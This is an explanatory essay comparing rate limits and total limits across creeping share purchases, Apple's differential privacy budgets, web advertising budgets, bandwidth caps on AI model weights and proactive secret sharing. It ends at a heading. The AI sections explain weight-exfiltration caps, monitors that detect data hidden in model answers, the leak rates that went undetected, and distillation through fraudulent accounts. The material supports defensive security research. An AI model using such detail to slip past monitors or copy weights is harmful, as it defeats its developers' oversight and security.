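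The delay gives a rival time to bid. Tata Steel began gradually buying more shares in the coal company Riversdale Mining in July 2009 and added 7.75 percentage points to its stake in a little over a year. Before it had finished, Rio Tinto bid about A$4 billion for the whole company. Tata and another large shareholder held out until Rio raised its offer from A$16 to A$16.50 a share, and Tata then sold its stake for A$1.1 billion. The slow purchases ended in an offer to all shareholders, at a price that Tata's stake had helped to raise. This is a favourable example, though, because Riversdale was large enough to attract a global mining company, while the median target of a creeping investor was worth only A$35 million.

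The board can resist, as Molins did, and the former judge Bob Austin told InvestSMART that a resolute board can do a lot to keep control. However, 65% of the creeping investors in the Australian data already had a seat on the target's board when they started buying, and another 14% gained one during or after their purchases. Many of the boards that were supposed to respond to the buyer therefore included the buyer or a representative.

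Small shareholders are in an even weaker position. Suppose they would all do best by refusing to sell until the investor makes a proper bid. Each knows that if enough of the others sell, those who remain will be a powerless minority. Each therefore has a reason to sell now at the market price, even though selling helps the investor reach control. An extra year doesn't solve this problem unless they can use it to agree on a joint response.

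Regulators could intervene, but mostly against investors who bought quickly or secretly. Australia's Takeovers Panel can declare an acquisition unacceptable, and it describes creeping as permitted only through "a gradual and open process". An investor who buys slowly and files every notice passes that test, however large the total stake becomes. The competition regulator did look at the total in the WAN case. The ACCC's *Seven Network Limited completed acquisition of West Australian Newspaper Holdings Ltd* cites the pattern of small, incremental purchases and the new board seats as reasons for the review. But the ACCC was assessing competition between television and newspapers, so it had no reason to ask whether WAN's shareholders had received a premium.

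Critics mainly object that buyers pay no premium for control. ASIC's chairman, Greg Medcraft, complained in 2012 that investors were aggressively seeking control this way. da Silva Rosa and colleagues doubt that Packer's pace at Crown, 13 percentage points in three years, counts as aggressive. They also argue that nobody who buys a share is promised a premium, since its price already reflects the chance that control will change without one. Banning creeping would remove a buyer from the market for small companies' shares, which can be hard to sell. They conclude that there is no pressing reason to change the rule.

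Their evidence is good on how fast investors creep and how far they get. It doesn't compare what the remaining shareholders earned with what a bid would have paid them, so the main complaint is unresolved. The reply about Packer's pace also misses part of the objection. A slow purchase is better than a fast one if somebody can use the extra time to stop it or get a better price. WAN's board had six months before Seven could buy again, and it gave in.

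The same body of law already contains limits that do not depend on a quick response. Parliament could require a shareholders' vote, like the one in section 611, before a creeping investor goes beyond 25% or 30%, so that the allowance would refill only with permission. Gambling rules go further by limiting the total holding. In 2012 they held Packer to 10% of Echo Entertainment, a rival casino company, unless he got approval for more. When a royal commission in the state of Victoria later examined Crown, Consolidated Press Holdings (2021), Packer's private company, argued that a cap on shareholdings there was unnecessary and undesirable, and that any cap should be no lower than 20%.

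## Apple's daily privacy budget

A company can't give back what it has learned about a person the way a creeping investor can sell shares, as Packer did with part of his stake in Crown. Since 2016, Apple has collected statistics from its users' devices, such as which emoji people type most often, under a limit on how much each device may reveal per day. Outside researchers examined the limit in 2017 and found that it reset every day, with no cap on the total a device could reveal over its lifetime.

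### How noise protects an answer

Apple's limit relies on differential privacy, a mathematical standard for learning about a group while learning little about any one member. Companies can meet it by adding random noise to the data. Suppose a company wants to know how many of its users have a certain medical condition. Each phone sends the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer 27% of the time. A single "yes" is weak evidence that the phone's owner has the condition, because the phones of people without it also send many. But the company knows the error rate, so if a million phones answer, it can subtract the expected errors and estimate the total quite accurately.

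The amount of noise depends on a number called epsilon (ε). A report meets the standard at a given ε if changing the truth about one person makes any possible report at most e^ε times as likely, where e is about 2.718. In the example, a "yes" is about 2.7 times (73/27) as likely from somebody with the condition as from somebody without it, so ε is 1. A higher ε means less privacy because the phone sends the wrong answer less often, 12% of the time when ε is 2 and less than 2% when ε is 4.

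Epsilon also limits what an observer can conclude. Anyone who sees the report can multiply their earlier odds about the person by at most the same factor:

new odds ≤ e^ε × old odds.

If the phone answers again the next day with fresh noise, the observer can multiply by e^ε a second time, for a total factor of e^(2ε). Epsilons from repeated reports therefore add up, a result known as composition. Because an observer can keep old reports, this accumulated total doesn't level off as the purchasing firm's losses did under steady refunds.

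The stock grows steadily, but most of the harm arrives within a narrow range. Take a condition that one person in a million has.

| Total epsilon spent on this fact | Highest chance the reports can justify |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 in a million |
| 8 | 0.3% |
| 14 | 55% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

These are upper limits. At an ε of 1 a day, an observer would have at most roughly even odds of being right after 14 days. In practice, some wrong answers would cancel out right ones, so the observer would typically need about 30 days to reach those odds.

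### What Apple's software allowed in 2017

Apple announced its system in June 2016 without publishing the epsilons or the number of reports a device could send. In *Privacy Loss in Apple’s Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked out both from the software. They decompiled Apple's code, traced it while it ran, changed its configuration files to see what happened, and read the reports that a Mac prepared for Apple.

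When a user typed an emoji, or a new word in the Notes app, the Mac immediately added noise and stored the noisy version in a database. Every 18 hours, a program put some of the stored records in a report. Each record in the report used one unit of the balance for that kind of data, and another program topped up the balance once a day. In version 10.12.3, the settings for the four kinds of data Apple first announced were as follows.

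| Kind of data | Epsilon per item | Items per day | Epsilon per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep links (links to a page inside an app) | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | | 16 |

Apple set a per-action limit, since its code rejected any epsilon above 2 for a single item, and a rate limit of 16 a day. It set no limit on the total, so the permitted loss was 16 × 365 = 5,840 after a year and kept rising for as long as the user took part.

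No device used the full daily budget of 16. Macs did not yet report deep links, which left them at 6 a day. iPhones reported deep links but sent only one new word a day under iOS 10.1.1, which put them at 14. Even 6 a day adds up to 2,190 in a year.

Unspent balance also rolled over. A user who typed no emoji for 20 days built up a balance of 20. If that user then typed emoji in ten languages, the Mac could send ten records in one day's report and ten in the next. Twice in six months, Tang and colleagues saw a balance jump to the number of days since its creation. An emoji budget would hold roughly that much if the Mac had never spent any of it. They could not explain the jumps but suspected that Apple's server might have triggered them.

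Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, explained the iPhone figure to Wired with a simplified example. A person tells a health app about a one-in-a-million condition, and the phone reports it daily at an ε of 14. Since e^14 is about 1.2 million, a single report can raise the odds from one in a million to about even. A second report can multiply the odds by 1.2 million again, making the condition nearly certain.

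McSherry's example is a worst case. It uses the whole daily budget of 14 on one medical fact, but the 14 is a sum over four kinds of data, and ten of it is for deep links. In the macOS version that Tang and colleagues studied, health data had a separate budget of 2 a week, so the permitted total for that fact would have reached 14 after six weeks instead of one day. The example also requires Apple to know that both reports came from the same phone.

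A chronic illness lasts much longer than six weeks, and the permitted total would have kept growing after that. A daily refill does little harm when each day's data concerns something new, such as a website the user visits once, because only a few reports can describe that visit. It does more harm when the data concerns something that stays the same, because each new budget allows more reports about the same fact.

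### Do Apple's safeguards limit the total?

Apple strongly disputed the findings. It told Wired that users choose whether to take part, that it adds different amounts of noise to different kinds of data, and that the researchers had wrongly added up epsilons for data that Apple never combines. It also said that it doesn't build profiles of individuals over time and that it discards IP addresses, which could link reports to a device.

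Later in 2017, Apple published its own epsilons, which were no lower than those Tang and colleagues had found. For emoji, Tang and colleagues had found an ε of 1 and one item a day. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, a short guide covering newer software, gives an ε of 4 and one "donation" a day. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, kept by a researcher who blogs as Ted, converts Apple's published figures into daily ones, which total 54 across all the listed features. Apple would object to adding them up, and it would be right for a fact that appears in only one kind of data. But emoji alone still come to 4 a day, or 1,460 a year.

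The guarantee in Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* covers a single event, such as typing one emoji, so Apple's ε of 4 applies separately each time the user types it. If the user types the same emoji every day for a month, the privacy loss from the reports about that habit can total as much as 30 × 4 = 120.

Apple relies on several further safeguards, and they work in different ways.

Apple says that reports carry no device identifier and that its server discards IP addresses on arrival, then separates records by type and shuffles them. If Apple does all this, nobody can collect one person's reports and add them together, which defeats McSherry's attack. Ted notes that accounting for the shuffling would presumably give a stronger guarantee. These steps make the total information sent by a device much harder to use, but they don't limit that total, and the protection depends on what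 Apple does after receiving the reports.

Apple describes a "strict limit" on contributions from each user, but the published limits are all daily, so they slow the growth of each user's total without stopping it.

**Limited retention** comes closest to a real bound, because old reports are deleted as new ones arrive. The guide cited above sets a maximum of 18 months, while Apple gives three months in another version. At 4 a day, the emoji reports on file could reach about 360 in three months and 2,190 in 18. Both are far too many to protect anyone whose reports an observer could link. Deleting a report also doesn't undo any conclusion somebody has already drawn from it.

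Users can opt out of sending reports at any time, which limits their total privacy loss to what past reports have already caused. But a user who doesn't know that total has little reason to opt out.

Korolova, one of the researchers, replied to Apple that differential privacy exists so that users need not trust the company that collects their data. Apple could change how it handles identifiers without anyone outside noticing, but noise added on the phone protects the user whatever happens on the server. The digital-rights group Access Now, in *Differential privacy, part 3*, calls the protection strong in practice and thinks that even malicious employees could learn almost nothing new about a single user. It adds that Apple's account does not refute the finding that the privacy loss is unbounded in the long run. Both judgments seem right if Apple follows its own rules. The remark about malicious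 employees is too generous, though, because an employee who could make the server keep IP addresses would remove much of the protection.

It is unclear from Apple's recent documentation whether a lifetime total exists now. *Device Analytics & Privacy* (2025) lists differential privacy as one of several techniques and mentions that Apple may correlate some usage data across a user's devices without identifying the user to Apple. A separate Apple post on AI features describes using differential privacy to find popular requests for Genmoji, custom emoji that users create from descriptions. Apple polls randomly chosen devices about whether they have seen a phrase, and hundreds of people must use the phrase before Apple can discover it. Neither document gives an epsilon, refill rate or lifetime total.

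### Setting a lifetime total

Google had used permanent budgets since 2014 in RAPPOR, a system that collected statistics from its Chrome browser. Chrome stored one noisy version of a value and based all later reports of that value on it. Google could recover only the stored version, which might be wrong, no matter how many reports it averaged. Access Now examined the code and found 135 kinds of statistic. The permanent budget for repeated reports of one value was 4.39 for 107 kinds and 7.78 for the other 28.

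These totals applied to each value of each statistic, not to each person. For example, Chrome reported a site's address when the site displayed an invitation to install its app, and again, under a separate budget, when the user dismissed the invitation. Both reports revealed the same visit. If a browser had reported one unchanging value for every statistic, the permanent budgets would have added up to about 688. Google has since abandoned RAPPOR.

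A lifetime limit on each person's privacy loss would reduce accuracy, but perhaps by less than one might expect. Suppose 100 million phones take part, and each may send eight yes-or-no reports in its lifetime at an ε of 1. If the company spreads these reports over ten years, it receives about 219,000 a day, enough to estimate the share of people who use a particular emoji with a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. Even if somebody linked all eight reports from one phone, they could raise the estimated probability that its owner has a one-in-a-million condition to at most 0.3%. The company could rank the most popular emoji, but it could not discover a new word that only one person in ten thousand types.

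### Protection that weakens as data ages

A budget refresh restores the full allowance, however much a system has already revealed. In *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration* (NeurIPS 2024), Andersson, Henzinger and colleagues call this "very problematic" because reusing old data can multiply the privacy loss by the number of refreshes. They propose letting the guarantee for each piece of data weaken slowly instead.

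In their setting, a trusted operator sees exact data, such as visits to a website, and repeatedly publishes the running total with noise. The privacy loss for a visit that is d days old is ε × g(d), where g never decreases. If the operator simply adds fresh noise each day, g(d) = d, so the loss after a year is 365ε.

Their alternative reuses noise. The operator draws one random number for each day, one for each two-day block, one for each four-day block, and so on. Each published total includes the numbers for all the blocks that contain that day. An outsider then cannot easily tell an extra visit from slightly different noise in the few blocks that cover the time since the visit. Because the blocks double in length, the number needed grows very slowly, and so does the loss:

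g(d) = 2 log₂(d + 1) + 2.

With an ε of 1, the privacy loss is about 19 after one year and 26 after ten years, compared with 365 and 3,650 for fresh daily noise. The loss would take more than 700 years to double from its one-year level. The largest error in the published totals has the same order of growth under both methods, so the better privacy does not require a fundamentally less accurate count.

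This is still not a total limit, because the logarithm has no maximum, though that hardly matters for a single visit. But the guarantee covers only one visit. Somebody who goes to the same clinic's website every week creates a new item each time, and the losses add up. The approach also assumes that people mind less about old data, which is reasonable for a restaurant someone visited last year but not for a chronic illness. Because the operator sees the exact data, Apple could not adopt the method without giving up its promise never to receive raw data.

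### A separate budget for each week of browsing

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, is drafting a system that lets advertisers measure results without tracking individuals. Under W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), a browser keeps its own record of the ads it has shown. If the user later buys a pair of advertised shoes, the shop can request an encrypted report on which ads came before the purchase. A separate service combines reports from many people and adds noise before the shop sees any result.

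Each shop has a budget for each week's ads. If a purchase in week 4 leads the shop to ask about an ad from week 1, the browser deducts from the week 1 budget. When that budget runs out, the browser leaves that week's ads out of its reports, and encryption keeps the shop from noticing. The week 1 budget never refills, so it limits the total that reports can reveal about that week's ads. Apple's refills, by contrast, could allow new reports about old facts. Under the weekly system, each new week of browsing still brings a new budget, so there is no limit on what a shop can learn about the person over many years.

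*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Caulfield and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a $60 purchase. Reporting it uses 0.3 of the privacy budget for each week with a relevant ad and nothing from the other weeks. If each week's budget is 1, a shop could get three such reports on the same week but not a fourth.

A dishonest shop could register many domain names and collect a separate budget for each. W3C's draft therefore adds a global budget that all sites share. An attacker can exhaust this budget and block everyone else's reports, which is the same problem that colluding purchasing agents posed for a shared ledger. *Big Bird* proposes quotas on how much of the global budget each site can use and on how many new sites can draw on it after a single click. The researchers built the system into Firefox and tested it on real advertising data, and the quotas protected honest sites during an attack.

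W3C acknowledges that the privacy proof for each site's budget relies on assumptions that cannot hold in practice, such as that what one advertiser learns never changes what people do on another advertiser's site. The global guarantee does not need these assumptions, but the global budget has to be so large that W3C does not consider it meaningful protection on its own. Each browser also has its own budgets, so a person who uses two browsers can reveal twice as much.

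The W3C draft does prevent one kind of accidental budget refill. If a user clears the browsing history, the browser also loses its record of what each site has spent, and a site could then spend the same week's budget again. The draft blocks reports on the affected weeks, so the site cannot get a second budget for old ads.

| System | What has a total limit | What still refills or grows |
|---|---|---|
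| Apple, by its published figures | Nothing | Each feature's budget, every day |
| Google's RAPPOR | Repeated reports of one value for one statistic | New budgets for new values and other statistics |
| Gradual expiration | Nothing, strictly speaking | The loss on each item, very slowly |
| W3C's draft and *Big Bird* | Reports on one week's ads, for each site and for all sites together | New budgets for each new week |

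Other companies also renew their privacy budgets. Ted's list includes a Microsoft system that reports how long people use Windows apps, with an ε of 1.672 every six hours, or about 6.7 a day. A total limit is much easier to keep when an organisation publishes only once. Israel's Ministry of Health released a dataset of 2014 births at an ε of 9.98 for each birth. That figure will not rise unless the ministry publishes more from the same records.

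## Bandwidth caps that protect a model's weights

Apple's limit has to work on small amounts of data, because a few reports can reveal a fact about a person. Copying a large AI model requires taking far more, perhaps a terabyte, and a partial copy is nearly worthless, so AI companies have begun limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold their models.

### A file that works only when it is complete

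A language model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives good answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, points out that a thief can use or retrain a stolen copy at once, without doing any research (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

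A company cannot reverse the theft of its model's weights. Copying leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice, and nobody can check that a thief has deleted every copy. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that a thief who runs the model on other computers also escapes the company's monitoring and the filters that block dangerous answers. An intruder who only uses the model on the company's own computers loses access once the company finds out.

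The harm also has an approximate threshold. A model's calculations pass through all of its layers, so a copy with a third of the layers missing produces nonsense. A thief with 300 gigabytes of a one-terabyte model has therefore gained little, although an incomplete copy can still reveal some of the techniques behind the model. A compressed copy may work nearly as well as the original, so the owner should set the danger point K at the size of the smallest copy that would still be useful.

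### The caps that companies have described

Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It described most of the package's 100-odd security controls as ordinary good practice but considered these limits more unusual. It called them "preliminary" and gave no figure. An early benefit was that its engineers had to find out what data was leaving and why. The company eventually wants the limits to be low enough that a thief who had broken into much of its network would still struggle to take the weights before somebody noticed. It may later have to move the weights to a network with no outside connection.

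A cap on network traffic doesn't stop an employee who has permission to copy the weights. Anthropic therefore also uses a per-action limit. Anyone who needs access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval each time, and the permission expires automatically.

Anthropic did not design ASL-3 to stop governments that specifically target the company, although the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) counts capable nation-states among the threats to data centres that train advanced models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter proposal that does address such governments. It is a non-profit task force's first draft of requirements for the highest of the five levels of model-weight security that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined in a 2024 RAND report. The draft would put the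 weights in isolated "weight enclaves" and have hardware cap the data that flows out. Anything too large for the cap would have to travel on encrypted drives. The draft acknowledges contributions from OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, but notes that this does not imply endorsement.

A rate limit can't prevent theft of the weights for ever, though Thiergart and colleagues write that the cap would prevent it "even if attempts go undetected". They also say, more carefully, that theft should be infeasible within acceptable time scales. Those time scales would have to be long, because the adversary they have in mind has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and several years.

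### How long a terabyte takes

As with the purchasing agent's danger point, the shortest time a theft could take is the size of the copy divided by the cap, ignoring any burst allowance. The table below gives these times for one terabyte (a trillion bytes). The last column shows how much ordinary English text would fit under the same cap, at six bytes per word.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to take one terabyte | Text that fits in a day |
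|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days | 14 billion words |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 1.4 billion words |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3 years 2 months | 140 million words |

The cap has to apply to the combined traffic of all outgoing connections, just as fifty purchasing agents need a shared budget. A hundred connections at 10 kilobytes per second each would send 1 megabyte per second in total, which would put the company back in the first row.

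Even the first row may be too strict for a company with many customers. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. That is roughly 600 gigabytes a day, or 7 megabytes per second. A cap just high enough for this traffic would also let a terabyte out in 40 hours. Redwood Research assumed that a tenth of the words came from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A separate cap for GPT-4 could therefore have been about 0.7 megabytes per second, at which a terabyte would take 17 days to get out. A cap set at the average rate would also slow answers at busy times.

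A company can lower this floor by compressing the answers. In Redwood Research's scheme, a weaker model runs both inside and outside the protected area. It predicts what the strong model will write, so only the corrections need to cross the boundary. In a small experiment, this brought the data below one bit per token, compared with about 36 bits for plain text. At one bit per token, GPT-4's assumed traffic would have been 1.7 gigabytes a day, and sending a terabyte would have taken about 600 days. But the experiment used small models and their most predictable answers, so real customer conversations might not compress as well.

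*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes a stricter version for the most capable models. The strong model would answer only questions from a weaker "gateway" model, within a fixed number of bits, and the gateway model would write the full reply to the user.

Many newer models write long passages of reasoning before they answer. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing these passages inside the enclave so that they never leave it. Readers discussing *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) on the forum LessWrong noted that OpenAI's reasoning models probably do more computation per token sent to the user than the original GPT-4 did. If that trend continues, outgoing traffic will grow more slowly than the computing power used to produce it.

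Thiergart and colleagues consider an easier case, a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research. It has fewer outside customers, so it can set a lower cap. But it may want to train one model across several sites, which requires the sites to exchange large amounts of data. The draft acknowledges that the cap might make this infeasible.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) goes further and proposes purpose-built sites with one-way data links, fixed software and little outside connectivity. RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions would make them impractical for most other uses.

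### Noticing a slow leak

A bandwidth cap only delays the theft, so it protects the weights only if somebody discovers the theft and cuts the connection in time. At one megabyte per second, they have 12 days. Discovery is plausible if the theft causes an obvious jump in traffic. It is harder if an intruder controls the server that writes the model's answers and hides data in them, because the amount of traffic may stay the same.

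*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes having a second, trusted server rerun the model on the same prompts. Models generate words partly at random, but if the second server uses the same random numbers, it should nearly always produce the same words. Small rounding differences between computers cause some mismatches, and a server hiding data in its answers will cause others.

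The researchers estimate that, on a model with 30 billion parameters, this check would reduce the hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. For a one-terabyte model that sends out a terabyte a day, the minimum time to steal the whole model would rise from about one day to more than 200. The estimate assumes that the intruder does not also control the second server, and it extrapolates from models much smaller than the ones companies most want to protect.

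A patient thief might leave too little evidence in any one answer to justify an alarm, but a more sensitive alarm would go off more often on innocent answers. If each innocent answer had a 1% chance of setting it off, the chance of at least one false alarm in 250 such answers would be 92%, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, solve this by keeping a running score. It starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

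1 + λ(A − q).

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it does not. q is a cautious estimate of how often an innocent server produces such an answer, and λ controls how strongly each answer changes the score. If q is 0.1 and λ is 2, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8 and a clean one multiplies it by 0.8. If half of the answers are suspicious, the score passes 200 after about 13 answers.

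For an innocent server, the expected score never exceeds 1. A standard theorem then gives at most a 1-in-200 chance that the score will reach 200, however long the monitor runs. The actual monitor averages seven such scores, each for a different severity of mismatch. After allowing for errors in the estimates of q, the researchers put the total chance of a false alarm at no more than 1%.

Tests of the monitor covered four models, with 1,000 simulated series of 250 answers in each setting. The monitor caught a less informed intruder every time, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Results against a better-informed intruder were mixed. On one model, the monitor never caught a leak of about 0.03 bits per token within the 250 answers.

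At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 270 trillion tokens, more than five years of OpenAI's entire output at the rate Altman gave. But the researchers warn that small secrets could still leak. Their guarantee holds only while the model, the software and the mix of customers' prompts stay as they were when the company estimated q. These all change often, so companies would have to repeat the estimates.

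### Limiting the total

A limit on total outgoing data works even if nobody notices the theft. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* observes that if only 10 gigabytes ever leave a data centre, a thief cannot have taken more than 10 gigabytes. A company that keeps all outgoing data over a model's life below K therefore doesn't need to worry about a thief on its network who takes the weights slowly.

This works only if customers need less than K in total. Redwood Research did the calculation for a hypothetical future model that has 100 terabytes of weights and writes a short book for every person on Earth, or about 800 trillion tokens.

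| Data per token | Total sent to customers | Share of the model's size |
|---|---|---|
| 36 bits (plain text) | 3,600 terabytes | 36 times |
| 1 bit | 100 terabytes | Equal |
| 0.1 bits | 10 terabytes | One tenth |

A total limit would therefore be useless without compression, but would work comfortably if compression reached 0.1 bits. The experiment got slightly below one bit, which is borderline, and Redwood Research thought that reaching 0.1 would require further measures, such as training the strong model to be easier to predict. The post's author, who says he is not a security expert, gave the approach about a 25% chance of cheaply ruling out theft by any means short of a physical break-in. He gave compression and upload limits together about a 60% chance of being useful even without that guarantee.

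The count also has to include every way data can leave. Under the SL5 draft, large transfers would travel on drives, and one drive can hold a terabyte. Even a perfect network cap would not count those transfers, so they need their own approvals.

When the total runs out, the company has to stop selling access to the model or accept more risk. Replacing the model lets the company start a new total, since pieces of the old weights do not help complete a copy of the new ones. A lightly retrained version of the same model may be too similar for this to work. The company would also have to remove the old weights from the protected computers, or a thief could use the new allowance to finish copying them. Redwood Research also suggests regularly rearranging the weights so that pieces taken at different times no longer fit together, which would erase some of the thief's progress.

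### Waiting for the model to age

A low enough cap can also protect a model by delaying the theft until the model is obsolete. Rinberg and colleagues make this point about thefts that take months or years. As a measure of how quickly models age, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

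At that pace, a rival could train an equally good model with about 3% less computing power after 12 days, 28% less after 116 days, and 96% less after three years and two months. Suppose the original training used $100 million of computing. By the time a thief limited to 10 kilobytes per second had copied the whole model, a rival could train an equally good one for less than $4 million, even if computing had become no cheaper.

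The thief keeps every stolen byte, whereas the purchasing firm's losses shrank as refunds came in. But a complete copy of the weights is worth less each month. If the theft takes longer than the model stays valuable, a rate limit is enough, without a total limit or detection. The horizon T ends when the owner no longer has much to lose.

This reasoning assumes that the harm comes from losing a lead over competitors, but with ASL-3 Anthropic was mainly concerned that Claude Opus 4 might significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction, which it could not rule out. A model that can do this in 2025 can still do it in 2028, even if better models exist by then. The theft would add less danger by that time if the same help were freely available elsewhere, which would itself be dangerous, or if defences against such weapons had improved.

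A model's size and ageing do not protect the knowledge of how to build it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that important training techniques have no natural "size defense", because a person can explain some of them in a phone call. Even a training system with 50,000 lines of code is only about two megabytes, which would take a little over three minutes to send at 10 kilobytes per second. This knowledge may also stay useful longer than any single model, since a company can apply it to several generations of models.

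### Copying abilities through permitted questions

A competitor can also copy much of what a model does without taking its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it says violated Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported the same figures, presenting them as allegations by Anthropic.

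A bandwidth cap would not have helped, because the answers were the kind of data it has to let through. If they averaged 1,000 tokens, all 16 million came to roughly 70 gigabytes. That is about 7% of the size of a one-terabyte model, so even a total limit set just below the model's size would have allowed all of them.

The average account made about 670 exchanges. A customer who asks ten questions a day reaches that number in less than ten weeks, so a per-account limit strict enough to matter would also have affected many ordinary customers.

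As with the fifty purchasing agents, limits on each account do not bound the total. If Anthropic had allowed 100 exchanges per account per day, the three developers could have used their 24,000 accounts to make 2.4 million exchanges a day and reach 16 million in a week. A limit of ten a day would have stretched this to 67 days, but only if the number of accounts stayed the same.

A shared limit is much harder to apply here, because Anthropic has to work out which accounts belong to a customer who is trying to hide the connection. A single limit on all customers' combined use would avoid this, but the copying could then use up capacity that honest customers need. Checking customers' identities before they open accounts is probably more useful, because it limits how many allowances one organisation can collect.

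The harm from distillation also has no clear threshold. A thief with only half of a model's weights has almost nothing useful, but half of the 16 million exchanges could still have improved another model a good deal. Discovering the copying halfway through therefore prevents only part of the harm, because Anthropic can close the accounts but can't take back the answers already sent.

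## Secrets split among servers: making a rate limit work by erasing progress

The owner of some secrets can make a thief's earlier progress useless, which isn't possible with copied answers. Redwood Research's idea of regularly rearranging a model's weights is a rough version of this. Cryptographers can do it exactly for keys and other short secrets, and can prove when it works.

### Two pieces reveal nothing, three reveal everything

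A company that keeps a secret key on one computer loses the key if that computer fails. If it puts copies on five computers, a thief has five places to steal it from. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to avoid both problems by splitting a secret number into n pieces. Any k pieces are enough to work out the secret, but k − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it.

In the simplest case, the owner draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives two people one point each. Together they can redraw the line and read off the secret. One person alone could draw a line from their point to any height on the axis, so they learn nothing about the secret. To require three pieces, the owner uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

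Suppose a safe's code is a number from 0 to 100, and the code is 37. The owner picks two random numbers, here 20 and 5, and uses the curve

q(x) = 37 + 20x + 5x².

The arithmetic wraps around at 101, the way a clock wraps around at 12, so 142 becomes 41. (Without this, the size of a piece could give away something about the code.) Server 1 receives q(1), server 2 receives q(2), and so on, which gives five servers the pieces 62, 97, 41, 96 and 60. Anyone with the first three can compute

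3 × 62 − 3 × 97 + 41 = −64,

which wraps around to 37. Somebody with only the 62 and the 97 can work out that the code is server 3's piece minus 4. But that piece could be any number from 0 to 100, and each one gives a different code, so the thief knows no more than before the first break-in.

This makes the threshold exact, whereas the threshold for controlling a company or having a usable copy of a model lies somewhere within a range. The owner can also lose any two of the five pieces and still open the safe.

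### One server a month

Earlier work on splitting secrets and computations among machines mostly assumed that an attacker could corrupt only a fixed minority of them. In *How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) considered an intruder that controls only a small share of the machines at any one time but may visit all of them over the years. This intruder, which cryptographers call a mobile adversary, is a patient agent under a rate limit, with no limit on the total number of machines it can corrupt over time.

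Suppose such an intruder can break into one of the five servers each month. It copies 62 from server 1 in January, 97 from server 2 in February and 41 from server 3 in March, and then it has the code. If better security slows it to one server every two months, it has the code by May.

Shamir had already noticed the problem and proposed a remedy. The owner can draw a new curve through the same secret and hand out new pieces, which don't combine with the old ones. But whoever draws the new curve has to know the secret, so the whole secret is back on one computer. Ostrovsky and Yung proposed a mainly theoretical design in which the servers change the pieces together. In 1995, Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues published a more practical protocol in *Proactive Secret Sharing*.

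### Adding shares of zero

At the start of each period, every server draws a random curve that equals zero at x = 0. Server 1 might draw 7x + 3x². It then sends each of the other servers the curve's value at that server's position, so server 2 receives 26 and server 3 receives 48. Each server adds the four numbers it received, and the value of its own curve at its own position, to its piece. It then deletes the old piece and all five numbers.

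Suppose the five curves add up to 30x + 8x².

| Server | Old piece | Amount added | New piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 38 | 100 |
| 2 | 97 | 92 | 88 |
| 3 | 41 | 61 | 1 |
| 4 | 96 | 46 | 41 |
| 5 | 60 | 47 | 6 |

The servers have added zero at the point where the curve's value is the secret, so the code is still 37. Combining the first three new pieces gives 3 × 100 − 3 × 88 + 1 = 37. No server has learned the code in the process.

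If the servers do this at the end of February, the intruder starts March with the old pieces 62 and 97 and takes the new piece, 1, from server 3. The formula now gives −104, which wraps around to 98, the wrong code. The intruder is back to one useful piece, and no other calculation would help, because even two old pieces and two new ones together leave all 101 codes possible.

An intruder inside a server can see the curve that server draws. An intruder that knew every server's curve could update its old pieces by adding the right amounts to them. *Pivot* (2026), a proposal that uses the same kind of refresh, points out that one honest server's contribution is enough to make the total unpredictable.

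A server under the intruder's control could also draw a curve that is not zero at x = 0, which would change the code. In the 1995 protocol, each server therefore publishes scrambled values that let the others check their numbers without learning the curve. An intruder could also lock the owner out by ruining one piece a month, since only two good pieces would remain in the third month. Herzberg and colleagues have the servers look for damaged pieces at every refresh and rebuild them together, showing each rebuilt piece only to its holder.

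### How often to refresh

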